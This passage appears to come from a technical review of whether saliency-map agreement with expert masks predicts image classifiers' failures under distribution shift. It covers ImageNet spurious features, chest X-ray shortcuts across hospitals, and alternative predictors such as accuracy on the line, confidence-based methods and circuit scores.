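Noise and grey backgrounds may affect a network partly because they are unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using only unaltered photographs. They extended Singla and Feizi's labelling to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 of them. They then scored how strongly the cues appear in each image:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

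Here $S$ is the set of spurious features for the class, $r_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ responds to the image, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation within the class. For otters, the highest-ranked images have plenty of water and the lowest-ranked show otters on land. The spurious gap is a network's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images in each class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked.

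All 89 networks tested had a gap, typically between 10 and 30 points. The gaps varied about three times as much between classes as between networks, and different networks tended to have large gaps in the same classes. This makes it harder for any score to rank networks by their reliance on shortcuts, because networks trained on the same data have mostly learned the same shortcuts.

In about 16% of the classes, networks did worse when the cue was present. Accuracy on car wheels was 54 points lower in the images with the strongest cues, because those images usually show a whole car and the network predicts the car instead. Attribution on the car body would correctly show that the network relies on a spurious feature, but someone who expected the network to fail when the car was missing would have the direction of the effect wrong.

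Wang and colleagues also repaired five networks by retraining only the last layer, using the 100 training images per class with the weakest cues. The gap fell below 5 points, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. As on Waterbirds, the networks already had most of the features they needed.

### Editing the image

Sorting works only if the dataset contains enough images without the cue. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, generate edited images instead. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, turns an image into a code $z$. They move $z$ in the direction that lowers the classifier's prediction, usually until it has dropped by 0.6, and decode the result into a new image. They then show the original reconstruction and the edited image to a second classifier, which recognises the suspected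 shortcut, and compute

$$\text{relative change}=\frac{\text{change in the second classifier's output}}{\text{change in the first classifier's output}}.$$

If making a bird look less like a waterbird also makes the scene look less like water, the relative change is positive. A value near zero suggests that the bird classifier doesn't use the background.

Editing images can distinguish features that occupy the same place. Saliency maps for a "pointy nose" classifier and a "big nose" classifier looked nearly identical because both highlighted the nose. Edits that made a nose less pointy raised the "big nose" prediction, with a relative change of −0.86. The method can also test whether a classifier relies on gender in CelebA, where no mask could isolate that shortcut.

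Cohen and colleagues report AUC instead of worst-group accuracy. Their CelebA test is still demanding because it uses images that go against the usual correlation. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to images that a first network misclassified, and FLAC discourages a network from encoding gender.

| Task and shortcut | Training | Relative change | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, water | Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.69 |
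| | Group DRO | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| | Just Train Twice | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| CelebA blond hair, male (first set-up) | Ordinary | −0.052 | 0.91 |
| | Group DRO | 0.025 | 0.95 |
| CelebA blond hair, male (second set-up) | Ordinary | −0.081 | 0.77 |
| | FLAC, weaker penalty | −0.039 | 0.93 |
| | FLAC, stronger penalty | −0.051 | 0.92 |

Within each set-up, the closer the relative change is to zero, the higher the AUC. Relative change therefore tracked performance better here than the pointing game did on Waterbirds-100%, but this result comes from only eight models in three separate comparisons. The values can't be compared between set-ups. The first ordinary CelebA model and the more strongly penalised FLAC model have almost the same relative change, and the set-ups differ in more than the training method.

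The edits can reveal only features that the autoencoder can change. For Waterbirds, Cohen and colleagues used an autoencoder trained on general photographs, and it had difficulty altering the birds. The second classifier can also mislead, because it may have learned its own shortcut. For example, a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both respond to beaches will appear to share features even if neither has learned anything about the other's animal.

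## Chest X-rays from different hospitals and views

Chest X-rays have real shortcuts and shifts, unlike Waterbirds, where researchers created both. Hospitals differ in their scanners, procedures and patients, and often want to use models trained elsewhere. Radiologists have also provided reference annotations by outlining the signs of disease in thousands of images. Wrong predictions can delay treatment. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts such as patient positioning and text on the image as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models a year into the COVID-19 pandemic.

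Attributions have helped expose such shortcuts. But in studies that measured both agreement and accuracy after a shift, agreement did not reliably predict that accuracy. Training models to rely on outlines of the disease sometimes made them less accurate at other hospitals.

### Networks that recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 at Indiana. (An AUC of 0.5 is chance.)

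Much of the 0.931 AUC probably came from the network telling the two hospitals apart. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's, so ranking the images by hospital alone, with all of Mount Sinai's above all of NIH's, gives an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where this ranking doesn't help, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

Zech and colleagues tested this by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the two training hospitals had equal rates, AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When pneumonia appeared in 9.9% of Mount Sinai images and 0.1% of NIH images, AUC was 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 at Indiana.

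The evidence from attributions is less direct. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. These maps show that a network can recognise a hospital by its tokens, but they don't show that the pneumonia network did so.

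Masks probably can't fully exclude this kind of shortcut, because a network could probably recognise the hospital from the lungs alone. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, their hospital network identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of about 36 regions on average. The features for each region also draw on its surroundings, so this may overstate how much information the region itself contains.

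Another network perfectly separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, which affects every pixel.

### COVID-19 models at new hospitals

Early in the pandemic, many groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive and negative images from different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built two datasets to study the problem. One combined COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with negative images from the NIH. The other combined positive and negative images from separate collections in the Valencia region of Spain.

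The networks were nearly perfect on new images from their own training sources, with AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995, but fell to 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset (DeGrave, 2024, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*). They lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Nine other architectures also did much worse on the unfamiliar dataset.

Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. No more than four of 1,000 swaps of random patches had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the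 top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds more than nearly all random changes.

These studies made it plausible that attribution outside the lungs predicts failure at a new hospital. But they had no robust network for comparison, so they couldn't show that such a network would have less attribution outside the lungs.

A shortcut may also keep working at another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in images from either dataset. If sex or direction is related to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model can rely on it and still pass an external test. Low agreement would then correctly indicate a shortcut but wrongly predict a drop in accuracy.

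Shortcuts with no particular location, such as blur, also occur in real medical data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that an image's sharpness and contrast help predict its label in COVIDx, an open COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

### Reversing the site or the view

Viviano and colleagues compared networks that differed in robustness. They trained a ResNet-18 in six ways on data with a shortcut, reversed the shortcut in the test set, and repeated the final training with ten random seeds per method. These are the five alternatives to ordinary training:

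- *Masked* trains on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and tests on ordinary images.
- *ActDiff* penalises differences between the network's internal features for the original image and for the shuffled version.
- *Adversarial* trains a second network to tell original from shuffled images by those features, and trains the classifier to fool it.
- *RRR* is Ross and colleagues' penalty on gradients outside the mask.
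- *GradMask* is a similar penalty, but on the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.

If $\tilde x$ is the shuffled version of image $x$ and $o$ gives the features in one layer, ActDiff minimises

$$\text{classification loss}+\lambda\,\|o(x)-o(\tilde x)\|_2.$$

It never acts on an attribution map, so agreement scores remain an independent check on it.

IoU and AUC rose together on their synthetic task with crosses, but the two X-ray tasks were less tidy.

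In the site task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in images from NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. PadChest supplied 90% of the images with enlarged hearts in the training set but only 10% in the test set. Each site supplied half of the images in both sets, and half of the images showed an enlarged heart. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where Viviano and colleagues had seen differences between the sites.

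The view task was to detect pneumonia. X-rays pass through the patient from back to front in a PA view and from front to back in an AP view. AP views are common when a patient is too ill to stand. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls view position "a well-documented source of domain shift", so it uses only PA images to compare hospitals. Viviano and colleagues took 90% of the positive training images from one view and 90% of the positive test images from the other. The masks were boxes that experts drew around the signs of pneumonia.

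The table gives average test AUC, and IoU based on integrated gradients. The last row is for ordinary networks trained and tested on data without the correlation.

| Training | Site task, AUC | Site task, IoU | View task, AUC | View task, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
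| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, no correlation | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

On the site task, ActDiff and GradMask raised both AUC and IoU. On the view task, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, the best of the six methods, but lowered IoU from 0.05 to 0.02, the worst. IoU also fell when Viviano and colleagues computed it from input gradients or occlusion. GradMask raised IoU to 0.08, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than chance. Across the six methods, mean IoU and mean AUC correlate at about 0.49 on the site task and −0.12 on the view task. When Viviano and colleagues plotted every seed, neither X-ray task showed the clear positive relation found on the synthetic task.

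The results for the ordinary networks fit the detection claim better. On both tasks, the network trained without the correlation had a higher IoU and a much higher AUC than the one trained with it. Again, agreement distinguished two very different models but ranked a larger set poorly.

The IoUs on the view task are so low that they may contain little information about any of these networks. If the boxes covered a tenth of the image, choosing the same number of pixels at random would give an IoU of about 0.05. The difference between 0.05 and 0.02 is therefore weak evidence that ActDiff made the network rely less on the regions inside the boxes. But the comparison shows that AUC can rise by 0.48 without any improvement in agreement.

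The tasks may have differed because of where the shortcut was in the image. The circle excluded some of the differences between sites, so moving attribution into it could reduce the network's reliance on them. A change of view alters the whole image, including the area inside a pneumonia box, so a network can respond to the view even when all its attribution is in the box. Even on the site task, ActDiff and GradMask stayed far below the AUC of 0.93 that ordinary training reached without the correlation, which suggests that the networks still relied on much of the shortcut.

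### Was the penalty responsible?

ActDiff's gain on the view task may have had little to do with the masks. Viviano and colleagues ran a second hyperparameter search that allowed much smaller values of $\lambda$. The selected value was about $10^{-12}$, and AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. They suspect that even a tiny penalty has a strong effect when the masks are small. But a weight of $10^{-12}$ should have almost no effect on training, and the gain could instead come from the learning rate, which was nearly 600 times lower than for the ordinary network. Training the ordinary network at that rate would help to separate the two explanations.

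The gains also depended on having shifted data for tuning. In the main experiment, the validation images had the same reversed correlation as the test images. Viviano and colleagues then gave the validation images the same correlation as the training images and set $\lambda$ to 1, since they could no longer tune it. On the view task, ActDiff had an AUC of 0.33, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. On the site task, GradMask still helped (0.74 compared with 0.64), and Masked, which has no $\lambda$, reached 0.78.

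When the data contained no shortcut, higher agreement brought little benefit. GradMask raised IoU on the site task from 0.42 to 0.48, but AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. None of the methods improved either measure on the view task.

Viviano and colleagues now doubt that saliency maps can diagnose whether a model has learned a shortcut, but they don't claim to have ruled out a relationship. Their samples were small, with about 5,500 training images for the site task and 2,700 for the view task, and their shifts were larger than most hospitals would see. They also note that their methods can't remove a confounder inside the mask. A useful feature learned from inside the mask may also respond to similar patterns elsewhere, which would put attribution outside the mask at test time.

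### Outlines of a collapsed lung

In the site and view tasks, the researchers engineered the shift. Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022) used more natural shifts in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* and asked whether masks of the disease help at all. They trained networks on NIH images to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung.

They tested the networks on four target sets. One came from a hospital in Boston (MIMIC-CXR) and one from Stanford (CheXpert). A second Stanford set had patients with an average age of about 90. The fourth came from NIH itself, with an average age of 71 instead of 51, so its main shift was in age. They trained a ResNet-50 with ActDiff or RRR, using radiologists' outlines of the collapsed area as masks, and averaged the results over ten seeds. The table gives AUC in percentage points, and its last column uses different masks,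 described below.

| Test set | Ordinary | RRR, lesion masks | ActDiff, lesion masks | ActDiff, lung-edge masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, same source as training | 83.5 | 83.5 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| Boston | 77.5 | 76.6 | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| Stanford | 80.7 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 80.2 |
| Stanford, older patients | 74.0 | 71.6 | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| NIH, older patients | 73.4 | 73.1 | 69.8 | 73.1 |

Guiding the networks to the lesion made them less accurate on all four target sets. ActDiff's average loss was 6.85 points. The paper gives RRR's average loss as 1.53 points, although the AUCs in its table imply about 1.3. Different training lengths could explain part of these losses, because Parmar and colleagues trained the ordinary network for 15 epochs and the others for 100.

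Parmar and colleagues suspected that the masks excluded useful evidence. An earlier project had recorded where an expert looked while labelling the training images, and the expert's gaze covered most of the lung area, especially the top, but not the centre. A radiologist confirmed that the edges of the lungs matter most for this diagnosis. Averaging the lesion outlines also showed that most collapsed areas lie near the edges. They therefore drew new masks covering the edges of both lungs.

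With these masks, ActDiff recovered 6.32 of the 6.85 points. Training lasted equally long with both kinds of mask, so its length can't explain the difference. Mask size might explain some of it, because a larger mask restricts the network less, and a mask covering the whole image would amount to ordinary training. Enlarging the lesion masks recovered about 2.2 points. Testing randomly placed masks with the same area as the lung-edge masks would show how much of the remaining gain depended on location.

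Training with lung-edge masks beat ordinary training only with more data. When Parmar and colleagues increased the training and validation data from 1,170 to 8,540 images and used three seeds, ActDiff and RRR with lung-edge masks did better than ordinary training on every target set, by an average of 1.35 points. The largest gain was 2.9 points, for ActDiff on the Boston images, but several other gains were smaller than the uncertainty in the results.

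More training data also nearly removed the harm from lesion masks. The reported differences imply that, with the larger training set, networks guided by them averaged within about 0.1 points of ordinarily trained networks on the target sets. Lesion masks may therefore hurt mainly with small datasets, which are common in medicine.

With the larger training set, choosing masks by in-distribution accuracy would have meant choosing the wrong ones. On new images from the training source, accuracy was 1.3 points higher with lesion masks than with lung-edge masks for both methods. RRR with lesion masks also scored slightly higher than ordinary training.

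### Who decides what is relevant

Both kinds of mask came from expert knowledge. A lesion outline marks where the disease is, while a lung-edge mask marks where a radiologist looks to decide whether it is there. A healthy image has no lesion to outline, but to rule out a collapsed lung, a model still has to check the places where one could appear.

A network that used the whole lung edge would score low on agreement with the lesion outlines, because those outlines are tiny. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives their median size as 0.8% of the image in the collection from which Parmar and colleagues took their training data. One cell of a seven-by-seven Grad-CAM grid covers about 2% of the image, so even a map that highlighted only the cell containing the lesion would have an IoU of about 0.4 at most with a typical outline. The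 same network could score much higher against the lung-edge mask.

A mask chosen for better accuracy may still include shortcuts. Zech and colleagues note that NIH images of collapsed lungs often show the chest tubes used to treat them. A tube may cross the edge of the lung, so a network could rely on it and still agree with the lung-edge mask. Other hospitals use chest tubes too, so relying on them could even improve accuracy in an external test, but the network might miss patients who haven't yet been treated. Testing the networks on untreated patients would show whether the better masks had this problem.

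Parmar and colleagues measured accuracy, not agreement, so their results bear more on the causal claim than on the ranking claim. They show that training with an expert's mask can help or hurt, depending on what the expert was asked to mark. An agreement score also depends on that choice, and a hospital cannot tell from the score which mask would have been better.

### Recent tests at Stanford and Hanoi

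In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested agreement on a much larger scale. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer on NIH images, then evaluated them on images from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, one for each of 12 possible findings per image.

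They used two kinds of agreement. One was the pointing game, with Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines or boxes. Their main score, anatomical enrichment, used a broader annotation covering the lungs, the heart and the area around them:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

Dividing by area matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. A uniform map has an enrichment of 1 at any hospital.

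The table compares the pointing game with the change in average AUC relative to NIH, using only the findings labelled at both sites. The last column gives the AUC for using enrichment to separate correct predictions from false positives, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Hospital | Pointing game | Change in AUC from NIH | Enrichment as error detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | NIH | 49% | | 0.484 |
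| | Stanford | 54% | −0.033 | 0.487 |
| | Hanoi | 33% | +0.064 | 0.618 |
| Transformer | NIH | 19% | | 0.524 |
| | Stanford | 37% | −0.041 | 0.536 |
| | Hanoi | 22% | +0.069 | 0.522 |

Both models' attributions agreed best with the lesion annotations at Stanford, the only place where the models' AUC fell. DenseNet-121's agreed least at Hanoi, where its AUC rose. This comparison is rough because the hospitals differed in their mix of diseases and in their annotations. The Hanoi labels came from five radiologists, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so cleaner labels may explain the rise in AUC. Still, a hospital that judged transfer by lesion overlap would have wrongly concluded that these models transferred best to Stanford.

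Enrichment was no better at predicting the change in accuracy. At the new hospitals, DenseNet-121's maps became less concentrated on the chest for several findings (five of six at Stanford and four of ten at Hanoi) and more concentrated for none. But AUC fell at Stanford and rose at Hanoi.

Enrichment also rarely helped to identify individual mistakes. The maps for false positives were usually as concentrated on the chest as those for correct predictions. Viviano and colleagues had similarly found that their average maps for right and wrong predictions looked clearly different on the synthetic task but not on the X-rays. Chapagai and colleagues combined enrichment with measures of the model's confidence, using NIH data to set the weights, and could rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 in the error detector's AUC at any hospital.

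The relation between enrichment and correctness reversed between the two hospitals. Among DenseNet-121 predictions of similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at NIH but more often right at Hanoi. Adding enrichment with the NIH weights therefore lowered the detector's AUC at Hanoi by 0.023. Much of the change probably came from the mix of diseases, because enrichment was nearly useless within most individual findings at both hospitals. LIME and SHAP gave similar reversals, so the effect wasn't specific to Grad-CAM.

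These results support Viviano and colleagues' doubts under natural shifts, though they address a somewhat different question. An annotation that covers the whole chest is lenient, because a network can rely on a shortcut inside it. The experiment also compared only two models, too few to test whether lesion overlap ranks models by external accuracy. DenseNet-121 had the higher overlap and the higher AUC at all three hospitals, but choosing by AUC at NIH would have picked the same model.

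Chapagai and colleagues describe two other 2026 studies with similar results. Zain and colleagues concluded from the Hanoi images that overlap with radiologists' boxes isn't evidence of a correct diagnosis. Mamun and colleagues found that the share of attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable at an external site while the models' probabilities became less reliable.

Lesion overlap can be hard to compare between hospitals. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) applied a method for locating disease to the Stanford annotations without adjusting it. When an IoU of 0.1 counted as a success, the method did worse than class activation mapping, a simpler relative of Grad-CAM, but better than a gradient-weighted version. At a threshold of 0.5, it did not differ significantly from either. Large boxes that merely contained the lesion scored well at the looser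 threshold, and the methods that drew larger boxes on one dataset drew smaller ones on the other. A hospital's agreement scores could therefore change because of box size, even if the model relied on the same evidence as before.

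## How agreement compares with other predictors of failure

An agreement score takes a lot of work to produce, because someone has to mark the relevant parts of many images. That work is worthwhile only if the score predicts something that easier measurements miss. The easiest is ID accuracy, which most teams already have. Other predictors, which also don't need marked images, use a model's confidence, a comparison of its answers with another model's, or its internal activations and connections.

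### Accuracy on the line

If one plots OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for many models, the points often lie close to a straight line. Miller and colleagues called this pattern accuracy on the line in 2021. The line appears after rescaling both accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches differences near 100%:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})$$

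The fit can be very good. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.89 for wildlife photographs from a new location, 0.86 for chest X-rays from a new hospital and 0.81 for sketches of objects.

Models on such a line can still lose a lot of accuracy. With $a=-1$ and $b=1$, a model that is 84% accurate on ID data is 50% accurate on OOD data, and one that is 98% accurate drops to 85%. ID accuracy ranks these models perfectly by OOD accuracy, but someone with only ID data couldn't know that $a$ was −1.

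Other scores could still explain some of the scatter around the line, but agreement added almost nothing in the VisFIS forecasting tests. The line also doesn't always hold. Salaudeen and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues (2023), who found other patterns on some real datasets with a more varied set of models.

### Subsets where better models do worse

Salaudeen and colleagues suspected that a good fit on average could hide groups of images where ID accuracy misleads. Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of trained models and a record of which OOD examples each one gets right. It then searches for a subset $s$ of a chosen size $S$ that makes the correlation as low as possible:

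$$\min_{s}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\,s}\big)\quad\text{with } |s|=S$$

They chose each subset using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| OOD data | Models | OOD examples | Largest subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
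| Online comments, other groups mentioned | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS, new photo collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita, new location | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on a subset containing more than three-quarters of the images. Both can be true if accuracy on the remaining images rises steeply with ID accuracy. Suppose a model with higher ID accuracy scores 2 points lower on 77% of the images and 20 points higher on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy is still about 3 points higher.

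The correlation was close to zero on the most frequently misclassified images, so the selected subsets aren't just the hardest examples. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Choosing the subset with one family of architectures and testing it on another weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

It is less clear what the images in a subset have in common. In the chest X-ray subset, 68% of patients had a certain category of pleural condition, compared with 61% overall, and the mix of patients by sex and race also differed. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to shortcuts, but a systematic difference in how two hospitals label their images might produce the same pattern. A model that had learned the first hospital's labelling habits especially well would then look worse at the second.

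Ying and colleagues controlled for ID accuracy, but they predicted accuracy averaged over all the OOD questions. Agreement might still predict failure on subsets like these, where ID accuracy is misleading, even if it adds nothing on average. This is an inference, since neither paper measured agreement on such subsets, but the linear example shows how it could happen. When the cue reversed, models with higher ID accuracy did worse, and agreement still ranked them correctly.

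The test would also be demanding. Suppose agreement correlates with ID accuracy at 0.6 and contains no other information about robustness. On the X-ray subset, we would expect it to correlate with OOD accuracy at about 0.6 × −0.60 = −0.36. A clearly positive correlation would be good evidence that agreement measures something ID accuracy doesn't. I am less hopeful about tissue slides, because staining differences affect the whole image and a mask can't exclude them.

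### Confidence and agreement between models

A model's own outputs on new data give some warning of failure, even without labels. For example, if a model is 80% accurate on in-distribution images, average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on 80% of those images. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on only 60% of the new images, ATC predicts 60% accuracy. ATC fails when the model is confidently wrong, as it may well be when a shortcut is present but no longer matches the label.

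Another method, ALine-D, measures how often pairs of models give the same answer. On many benchmarks where models' ID and OOD accuracies fall on a line, their ID and OOD agreement rates fall on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can estimate the line from agreement rates and use it to convert each model's ID accuracy into a predicted OOD accuracy. This agreement doesn't involve human annotations or attributions. Two models that share a shortcut will often agree with each other, though both may agree poorly with a human annotation.

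*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compared many such predictors on 48 models, which combined four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation. The distribution shifts were changes in visual style, such as from photographs to sketches. These are some of the predictors' rank correlations with OOD accuracy.

| Predictor | Target data | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
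|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | None | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| ATC | Unlabelled | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Entropy of predictions | Unlabelled | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| ALine-D | Unlabelled | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Circuit alignment score | None | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

ID accuracy did at least as well here as the output-based methods, even though those methods had access to the new images. The output-based methods can also estimate how far accuracy will fall. On PACS, ALine-D's estimates were off by 4.9 points on average and ATC's by 5.3.

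### Scores from a model's circuits

The last row of the table is Banerjee and colleagues' own score. A circuit is the part of a network, including its units and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. They extract a circuit for every class in every training domain (photographs, paintings and so on), and measure how similar the circuits are across two domains. With $S_{ij}$ for the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one domain and class $j$ in the other, and $c$ classes, the score is

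$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii}-\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}S_{ij}.$$

The agreement score is high when a network recognises dogs in photographs and paintings in much the same way and uses a different circuit for horses. Computing the score does not require anyone to judge whether the network's way of recognising dogs is sensible.

The score needs data from several training domains, though none from the new domain. With only one training domain, its rank correlation with OOD accuracy was between about 0.39 and 0.52, so a hospital with data from a single site would gain little from it. The choice of models may also have made the score look more predictive. The networks with the highest scores and OOD accuracies mostly used a training objective called invariant risk minimisation, and those with the lowest used ordinary training. Yet Salaudeen and colleagues note that earlier studies found no such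 method that consistently beats ordinary training on these benchmarks. It would be useful to repeat the comparison on models where the training objective matters less.

*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces two circuit scores for vision transformers. Both scores are also based on attributions, but they use a version of integrated gradients to estimate how much each internal connection, instead of each pixel, affects the output. The first, dependency depth bias, compares the importance of deep and shallow layers and helps to choose between models before deployment. The second, the circuit shift score, measures how much the importance of one model's connections changes when the data change. The paper reports average improvements of 13.4% and 34.1% over existing predictors.

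*Inside-Out* tested dependency depth bias on up to 144 transformers per source of training data, with test data that differed in visual style, hospital or camera location. Across the 26 combinations of training and test data in its supplement, in-distribution (ID) accuracy explained an average of about 63% of the variance in out-of-distribution performance, and the best version of dependency depth bias explained about 78%. ID accuracy was the better predictor in only three combinations.

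Part of this success may reflect large differences in pretraining. On PACS, transformers trained from scratch averaged 20% OOD accuracy, compared with 68% for those pretrained on the largest version of ImageNet. Telling such different models apart is easier than choosing among several good ones. The results also depend heavily on the boundary between "shallow" and "deep". One version of the score explained 75% of the variance with the best boundary and 43% to 49% with the others, and finding the best boundary required OOD results.

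The second score instead follows a single model across many new settings. It can be used to detect when a deployed model has reached data it handles badly, but not to choose which model to deploy. Both scores take more computation than confidence does. Extracting the circuit for 32 images took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for an ordinary prediction.

### The geometry of a network's features

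*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the features that a network passes to its last layer. Each class's images form a cloud of points in this feature space, and two properties of these clouds turned out to be useful. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads, giving most weight to the points that matter for separating classes. Effective utility runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than it needs to separate the classes.

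Chou and colleagues trained networks of several architectures on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, regularisation and random seed. All were at least 88% accurate on ID test images. They then froze the features and trained a new last layer to recognise the classes in other datasets. Networks with higher dimension and utility consistently did better on the new classes, while ID accuracy predicted performance only weakly and inconsistently. A plausible reason is that a network that keeps only the information it needs to tell ten classes apart has little that is useful for recognising others.

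Chou and colleagues next took 20 architectures for which the PyTorch library has an older and a newer set of ImageNet weights. The newer weights always have higher ID accuracy. For one small network, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 79%, but accuracy fell from 53% to 43% on car models and from 42% to 30% on aircraft. They report that the markers correctly predicted which weights would do better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while ID accuracy did so in 37%.

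However, always choosing the older weights would have done nearly as well, getting 85 of the 126 comparisons right (67%). The comparisons come from 14 architectures and nine datasets, and the markers favoured the older weights for 13 of the architectures. Their advantage over the simpler rule comes entirely from the other architecture, for which they correctly favoured the newer weights.

When the classes stayed the same and the images were noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted, ID accuracy was the best predictor. The geometric markers therefore predict how useful a network's features are for new classes, which is similar to what Bang and colleagues' one-shot test measured. Agreement had no correlation with accuracy in that test, but the two studies used different networks and datasets, so they don't show that the geometric markers are better predictors than agreement.

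### Forecasting individual answers

Some internal predictors estimate whether a particular answer is right. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used such predictors mainly on one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one of their five tasks, the model must decide whether a price lies between two limits. Earlier research had found where such a model stores the results of comparing the price with each limit.

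Their best method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model still uses this mechanism on a new prompt. It copies the stored result from the new prompt into the model's processing of other prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model's outputs change as the mechanism implies, the answer to the new prompt is probably right. Otherwise, the model may have reached its answer in a less reliable way.

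Changing the currency from dollars to lira lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. On these prompts, counterfactual simulation separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.856, compared with 0.631 for confidence and 0.627 for a classifier trained on the model's activations without regard to their causal role. Across ten shifts, including typos, translated names and reworded questions, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight.

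The method needs no reference annotations, but researchers have to propose the mechanism and locate it in the model. This is feasible for a task like comparing prices but much harder for a broad exam. On in-distribution questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the causal methods did no better than confidence. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the questions have little in common except their format.

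### Forecasting which rule a model will follow

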